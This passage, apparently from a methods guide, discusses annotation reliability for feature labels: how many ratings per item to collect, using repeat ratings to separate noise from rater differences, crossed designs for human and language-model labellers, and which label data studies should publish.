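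*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn et al., 2024) studied a similar trade-off for tests of which of two models better matches human ratings. In its simulations, five to ten ratings per item were too few for many measures. When the total number of ratings was fixed, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could give more reproducible results. The paper also cites a study that recommends collecting more items with one label each for training data. The best balance depends on what the researchers want to estimate and how the variances compare, so a small pilot study is more useful than a general rule.

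### Repeats and different instructions

When each person rates each feature only once, $E$ combines lasting differences in how each person sees a particular feature with noise that would change if the person answered again. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports the same problem in a crossed study of model labellers. Repeating some of the ratings separates the two, because the noise variance is half the average squared difference between a person's first and second answers.

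For example, if people changed 8% of their yes/no answers, the noise would account for 0.04 of $E$ and lasting differences for the remaining 0.02. Estimating the rate of change takes many repeats. If ten people each rated six features again and five of the 60 answers changed, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 4% to 18%. Repeating all 240 ratings would give a much better estimate, if the labellers are willing.

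The study should also vary the instructions, as in the experiment with shared-word and shared-meaning guidelines. With five people in each group and the invented variances, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 0.095. Only a difference of roughly 19 percentage points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance, so detecting smaller effects would take more people.

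*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) argues that researchers can average over versions of the instructions that differ only in wording and treat the variation as error, but that a version that changes what labellers are judging is a different measuring instrument. Ratings under "a shared word is enough" and "a shared meaning is required" therefore need separate results.

Model labellers need a crossed design too. Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three language models, each using four versions of the instructions and rating every text five times. Repeated ratings from one model with one set of instructions agreed almost perfectly (alpha between 0.91 and 0.94). But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable.

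Taking five ratings from the same model with the same instructions raised reliability to 0.78, while taking four ratings from two models with two wordings each raised it to 0.88. Kishore had built a bias into the data that made the models score longer texts higher, but none of these figures showed it. It appeared only when Kishore compared the models' ratings with human ones and checked whether the gap grew with length.

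### What to publish

Other researchers can repeat these calculations only if they know who gave each label. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated comparisons between two models by repeatedly drawing conversations and raters from the data. With the same number of ratings, one comparison gave p = 0.045 when they kept the same raters across all the conversations, and p = 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one. Ignoring individual raters' habits therefore made the evidence look stronger than it was.

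A study of feature labels should publish:

- **Individual labels.** Each should have an anonymous code for the labeller that stays the same throughout the dataset, together with any written reason. A majority vote or an average is not enough to recover $R$ or $E$, or to find groups of people who share a reading.
- **Full instructions.** These include the exact question, the answer options, any practice examples and feedback, and the version that each labeller received.
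- **How the researchers chose the examples.** Readers need the inputs themselves, the collections of text or images they came from, the range of activations they cover, and whether all labellers saw the same ones. The choice of features matters as well, including any that the researchers excluded.
- **Repeated labels.** Both answers should remain in the data, with the time between them. Replacing the first with the second would erase the evidence of how often people change their minds.
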